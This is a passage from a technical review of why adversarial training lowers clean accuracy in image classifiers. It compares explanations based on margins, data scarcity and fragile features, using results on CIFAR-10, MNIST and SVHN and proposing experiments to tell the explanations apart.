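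Applying the rule requires knowing every image that could belong to each class. With only the training images, the rule becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier that compares pixels, which works poorly for recognising photographs. A control experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that this is because images of the same class are not much closer to one another than to other images. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest training image with a different label was 0.479 with the true labels and 0.475 after they shuffled the labels at random. If images of the same class were much closer together, shuffling would have shortened this distance considerably.

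The CIFAR-10 images also passed the separation test with shuffled labels. The smallest distances were 0.125 between training images and 0.098 from test to training images, both more than twice the attack radius. A smooth and robust classifier therefore exists even for random labels, which no one could learn to predict on new images. The separation on CIFAR-10 seems to show mainly that 50,000 images are sparse in 3,072 dimensions.

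Yang and colleagues also trained networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-40-10 classified every test image correctly and had 99.99% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031, apparently under ten-step PGD. So ordinary architectures can represent a robust classifier for these images, but the experiment does not show that training can find one without seeing them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the full image distribution.

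### Smoothness in trained networks

To see where training falls short, Yang and colleagues estimated the local Lipschitz constant of several networks f as the average over test images of

max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞

The search for the maximum used ten PGD-like steps, so the true constants may be higher. The table compares the smaller MNIST network with the CIFAR-10 networks. Robust accuracy is measured under a ten-step PGD attack, with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.031 for CIFAR-10. A higher TRADES weight means a stronger penalty.

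| Dataset and training | Local Lipschitz constant | Clean training accuracy | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 67 | 100.0% | 99.2% | 59.8% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 9 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 97.2% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 426 | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, gradient regularization | 29 | 94.9% | 80.7% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 26 | 99.8% | 83.5% | 43.5% |
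| CIFAR-10, TRADES with weight 1 | 28 | 99.8% | 85.0% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with weight 6 | 13 | 98.9% | 84.5% | 48.6% |

The MNIST results show that a smoother function need not be less accurate, although MNIST is so easy that a small loss of accuracy might go unnoticed. When accuracy did drop on MNIST, the size of the network seemed to be responsible. TRADES with weight 6 lowered the smaller network's clean accuracy to 97.5% on both training and test images, but a larger network trained the same way had 99.6% clean accuracy and an even lower Lipschitz constant.

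On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by ten points on test images but barely changed it on training images. The network classified 93.5% of the training images correctly even under attack, so a lack of capacity to fit the training set cannot explain the loss. Further gains in smoothness also need not lower accuracy much, since raising the TRADES weight from 1 to 6 halved the Lipschitz constant but lowered clean accuracy by only half a point.

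Gradient regularization, which penalises large input gradients, made the network nearly as smooth as adversarial training did, but it gave half the robust accuracy and lost more clean accuracy. So a low Lipschitz constant is not enough for robustness. The proof above also requires a gap of 2 between the outputs for the correct class and the others. Halving all the outputs would halve both the constant and the gap without moving the boundary. Gradient regularization may have had a similar effect here, but Yang and colleagues do not report the gaps between outputs.

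### The generalization gap

Clean test accuracy equals clean training accuracy minus the clean generalization gap, so each drop in clean test accuracy is the drop in clean training accuracy plus the increase in the gap. The table gives both parts in percentage points, calculated from the accuracies that Yang and colleagues report.

| Dataset and training | Loss of clean accuracy | From lower training accuracy | From a wider gap |
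|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 10.3 | 0.2 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient regularization | 13.1 | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| SVHN, TRADES with weight 3 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Restricted ImageNet, adversarial | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with weight 6 | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from training methods that generalize badly. This fits adversarial training on CIFAR-10, where a wider generalization gap accounts for nearly all of the accuracy loss, but not TRADES on Restricted ImageNet, where it accounts for almost none. They also list gradient regularization among the methods that generalize much better than adversarial training, but its gap on CIFAR-10 was 14.2 points, close to adversarial training's 16.3.

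They then tried to narrow the gap with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. The table gives results without and with dropout. Robust accuracy is accuracy under ten-step PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Clean generalization gap | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, standard | 95.9% → 96.7% | 4.2 → 3.3 | 2.7% → 1.5% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 91.7% → 93.1% | 5.1 → −0.1 | 54.2% → 57.9% |
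| SVHN, TRADES with weight 3 | 91.9% → 94.1% | 7.5 → 0.5 | 54.4% → 62.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 83.5% → 85.2% | 16.3 → 14.5 | 43.5% → 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES with weight 3 | 85.6% → 86.4% | 14.2 → 12.6 | 46.6% → 49.0% |

On SVHN, dropout cut the TRADES network's generalization gap on perturbed images from 33.3 to 7.9 points. But poor generalization doesn't seem to explain all of the accuracy loss. With dropout, the adversarially trained SVHN network had no generalization gap left on clean images, partly because its training accuracy fell, yet it was still 3.6 points less accurate than the standard network with dropout. On CIFAR-10, dropout recovered only 1.7 of the 10.3 points lost to adversarial training, and the network's Lipschitz constant rose from 26 to 32. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

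### When the accurate features are fragile

A network with a wide generalization gap may lack features that carry over to new images. Tsipras and colleagues built a model in which every robust classifier has this problem, no matter how much data it trains on. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

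With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.06 can shift every weak feature towards the other class, which changes the average's mean to −0.03y and makes this classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time, and no attack smaller than 1 can change its answer.

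The conflict applies to every other classifier too. After the attack, a point whose strong feature is right looks exactly like an unperturbed point of the other class whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier can get only one of the two right. Unperturbed points whose strong feature is wrong make up 5% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy misclassifies at most a fifth of them, so under attack it is right on at most a fifth of the other 95%. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 19%. With 96% clean accuracy, the limit is 76%.

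The model also shows that long margins can accompany a loss of accuracy without causing it. Switching from the average to x₁ raises the typical ℓ∞ boundary distance from 0.03 to 1, far more than is needed to resist attacks of radius 0.06. But shortening that margin would not recover the lost accuracy, because any classifier with 95% robust accuracy at radius 0.06 has at most 95% clean accuracy.

Some of the evidence from images fits the explanation based on features. In Tsipras and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 92.2% with standard training to 89.6% with an ℓ∞ training radius of 2/255, 86.5% with 4/255 and 79.6% with 8/255. The smallest of these radii is 27 times smaller than the smallest distance between classes, so the loss there can't be explained by classes being too close together. A linear classifier for the digits 5 and 7 provided a more direct test of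 the role of features. Adversarial training removed the weight from pixels that correlate only weakly with the label. Standard training on only the strongly correlated pixels also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels made it more accurate but less robust.

### Objections to the model

Yang and colleagues reply that the model's classes overlap, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the normal distributions have unlimited tails. The theorem also requires an attack radius at least as large as the distance between a weak feature's class means, but the usual attack radii are much smaller than the measured distances between images of different classes. They conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

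This is correct about the model, but their measurements cannot show that photographs are different. Suppose we draw 50,000 points from the model with 10,000 weak features. Two points differ in each weak feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the ℓ∞ distance between them is the largest of these 10,000 differences. The closest two points from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, which is over 60 times the attack radius. The sample would therefore pass the separation test more easily than CIFAR-10 does, even though no accurate classifier is robust on new points from the model.

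*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) argues that the attack in this model does not produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition. With the numbers above, after the attack on a typical point, the weak features favour the other class by odds of about 66 million to one, while x₁ favours the original class by only 19 to one, so anyone who knew the distribution would change the label too. People usually still see the original object in a photograph after an attack at ℓ∞ 8/255, so the model is only loosely comparable to photographs.

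A weaker version of the argument is consistent with both objections. Tsipras and colleagues allow that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for a given benchmark. Even if one does, current networks may still get some of their accuracy from fragile features, and adversarial training would then lower that accuracy by making those features unusable.

### When robustness needs more data

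In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes with normally distributed features and opposite means. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with mean +1 or −1 depending on the class and a standard deviation of 5. We can use a single example, multiplied by its label, as the weights of a linear classifier. A new point of the positive class then scores about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right.

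An ℓ∞ attack of size 0.5 lowers the score by half the sum of the absolute weights. With one training example, that sum is about 40,700 because the weights contain the example's noise, so the attack lowers the score by about 20,000 and nearly always succeeds. Averaging 100 examples removes most of the noise and cuts the sum to about 10,100, so the attack lowers the score by only about 5,000 and nearly always fails. Schmidt and colleagues proved that when one example is enough for high clean accuracy, any learning algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly as ε²√d to be robust.

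In this model, however, averaging also improves clean accuracy, so the result can explain why robust accuracy is low but not why clean accuracy falls. The same is true of Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, in which a network fitted the training set even under ℓ∞ PGD attacks but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images.

*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues, 2024) summarises 2020 work on clean accuracy by Raghunathan and colleagues as showing that training on augmented data can increase the error on new data. This can happen even when the added example has the correct label. For example, suppose the target in a small regression problem is x₁ + x₂, and the only training example is (1, 0, 0), with target 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (1, 0, 0). Adding (1, −1, 1) to the input leaves the target unchanged, so we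 also train on (2, −1, 1) with target 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (1, ½, −½).

The weight on x₂ has improved, but the irrelevant x₃ now has a weight too. If the features vary independently around zero with variances 1, 1 and 9, the mean squared error on new inputs rises from 1 to 2.5. One more independent example would set all three weights to their correct values and eliminate this increase in error.

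Prach and Lampert prove that the data requirement can be far larger. For 50,000 training examples, their construction has 22 features that are each +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each of the 4.2 million combinations. One more feature reveals the label but is so small that an attack can erase it. A standard classifier can use this small feature and always be right. A robust classifier has to learn the rule, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of the combinations, so its robust accuracy on new examples is at most about 51%. If it ignores the small feature, its clean accuracy on new examples has the same limit, although it can memorise the training set perfectly.

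That matches the CIFAR-10 pattern of near-perfect training accuracy and a wide gap in clean accuracy. Enough data would remove the loss completely, unlike in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

To look for something similar in CIFAR-10, Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The first 16 components contain 72% of the variance, but a standard network trained on them alone had 43% test accuracy. Removing the first 512 components leaves only about 2% of the variance, yet a standard network still reached about 85%. On images that combined the first 16 components with everything after the 512th, standard training gave 86% clean accuracy, but a 1-Lipschitz network had only 35% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, compared with 61.7% for one of their networks on complete images.

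Much of the information that standard networks use on CIFAR-10 therefore lies in directions with little variance. Features in these directions are not necessarily fragile at this radius, because if pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, the part of an image beyond the first 512 components still has a typical ℓ2 length of about 2. As with the scaling results, these findings may not carry over fully to adversarial training.

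Other findings appear to contradict the data explanation. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when the training set was small, but reduced it when the set was large enough. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) argues that more data can widen the difference between robust and standard models. Prach and Lampert's construction suggests a way to reconcile these results with the data explanation. A standard network learns the easy, fragile feature from a few examples, while a robust network needs far more data to match its accuracy. The loss could then grow with the dataset before it shrinks. The most robust CIFAR-10 networks, which train on millions of generated images, do come within a few points of standard clean accuracy, but they are also larger than most.

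### An exact analysis of linear classifiers

Tanner and colleagues show when more data removes the effect of adversarial training and when it does not. They study linear classifiers on normally distributed inputs, with labels that come from a hidden weight vector plus some noise. As the number of examples n and the number of dimensions d grow in a fixed ratio α = n/d, the error rates settle at values that they obtain by solving eight equations. They split the error under attack into two parts:

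error under attack = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within the attack radius of the boundary.

If all features have the same variance and are equally exposed to attack, the difference between standard and adversarial training in both clean error and error under attack shrinks at least as fast as 1/α. With several types of features, the difference can persist no matter how much data there is.

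Adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy to gain boundary distance when features have unequal variances. In a two-feature example, the label is the sign of x₁ + x₂ and the features have variances 5 and 0.2, the values in one of Tanner and colleagues' simulations. The weights (1, 1) make no clean errors and give a root-mean-square ℓ2 distance to the boundary of 1.61. The weights (1, 0), which ignore the weak feature, raise this distance to 2.24 but misclassify 6.3% of clean inputs. If both variances were 1, the root-mean-square distance would be 1 for any weights, so adversarial training could not increase it by moving away from the accurate ones.

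Whether a defence reduces accuracy can depend on which features the attack targets. Tanner and colleagues found that when the attack targeted features unrelated to the label, sufficiently strong adversarial training brought the boundary error to zero without a trade-off with accuracy. The trade-off arose when the attack targeted features that help to predict the label. Concentrating the defence on fragile features lowered the boundary error but raised the clean error.

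They also tried the idea on real images, with a linear classifier that separates cars from trucks in CIFAR-10. Its error was 22.3% on clean images and 26.5% under attack. An attack restricted to the fragile components did just as much damage, while one restricted to the robust components did almost none. This is only an illustration, because they chose the cutoff between fragile and robust components by hand so that the fragile ones would account for most of the damage.

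Whether data or features explain the accuracy loss depends largely on whether robust features contain all the information that fragile ones do. They do in Prach and Lampert's construction, so enough data removes the loss, but they don't in the model of Tsipras and colleagues or in the example with two unequal variances, where the loss remains however much data is used. People can recognise slightly perturbed photographs, which suggests that robust features contain most of the information. But Tsipras and colleagues point out that networks outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly by using fragile features that people ignore.

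### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Researchers could test the explanations by varying either the amount of data or the boundary's geometry while holding the other fixed, because the explanations predict different results for the loss of clean accuracy.

| Explanation | More data, same margins | Same data, no margin beyond ε |
|---|---|---|
| Excess margin | Loss stays | Loss shrinks |
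| Too little data | Loss shrinks | Loss stays |
| Fragile features with unique information | Loss stays | Loss stays |

For the data experiment, one would train a standard and a robust network on each of several datasets, from 50,000 images to many millions. Both are needed because more data may also improve the standard network. The robust networks would need similar directional margins and curvature, which might require adjusting the training radius. Otherwise, a smaller accuracy loss would not show that a lack of data had caused the loss, because the extra data might also have shortened the excess margins.

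If the accuracy loss persisted in both experiments, one could test whether fragile features cause it by removing low-variance components from the images and retraining both networks. If the standard network depends on those components, it should then lose most of its accuracy advantage.

The geometry experiment needs a training method that shortens margins beyond ε without giving the network new information about the classes. Helper-based adversarial training adds such information, because its extra labels come from a more accurate standard network. A cleaner design would let two robust networks learn from the same standard network and penalise long margins in only one. The TRADES networks that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 come close to changing geometry alone, since they share their data and architecture. Their clean accuracy stayed between 84.5% and 85.6% while the Lipschitz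 constant fell by half, but without measurements of directional margins, these results can't be used to test the excess-margin explanation.
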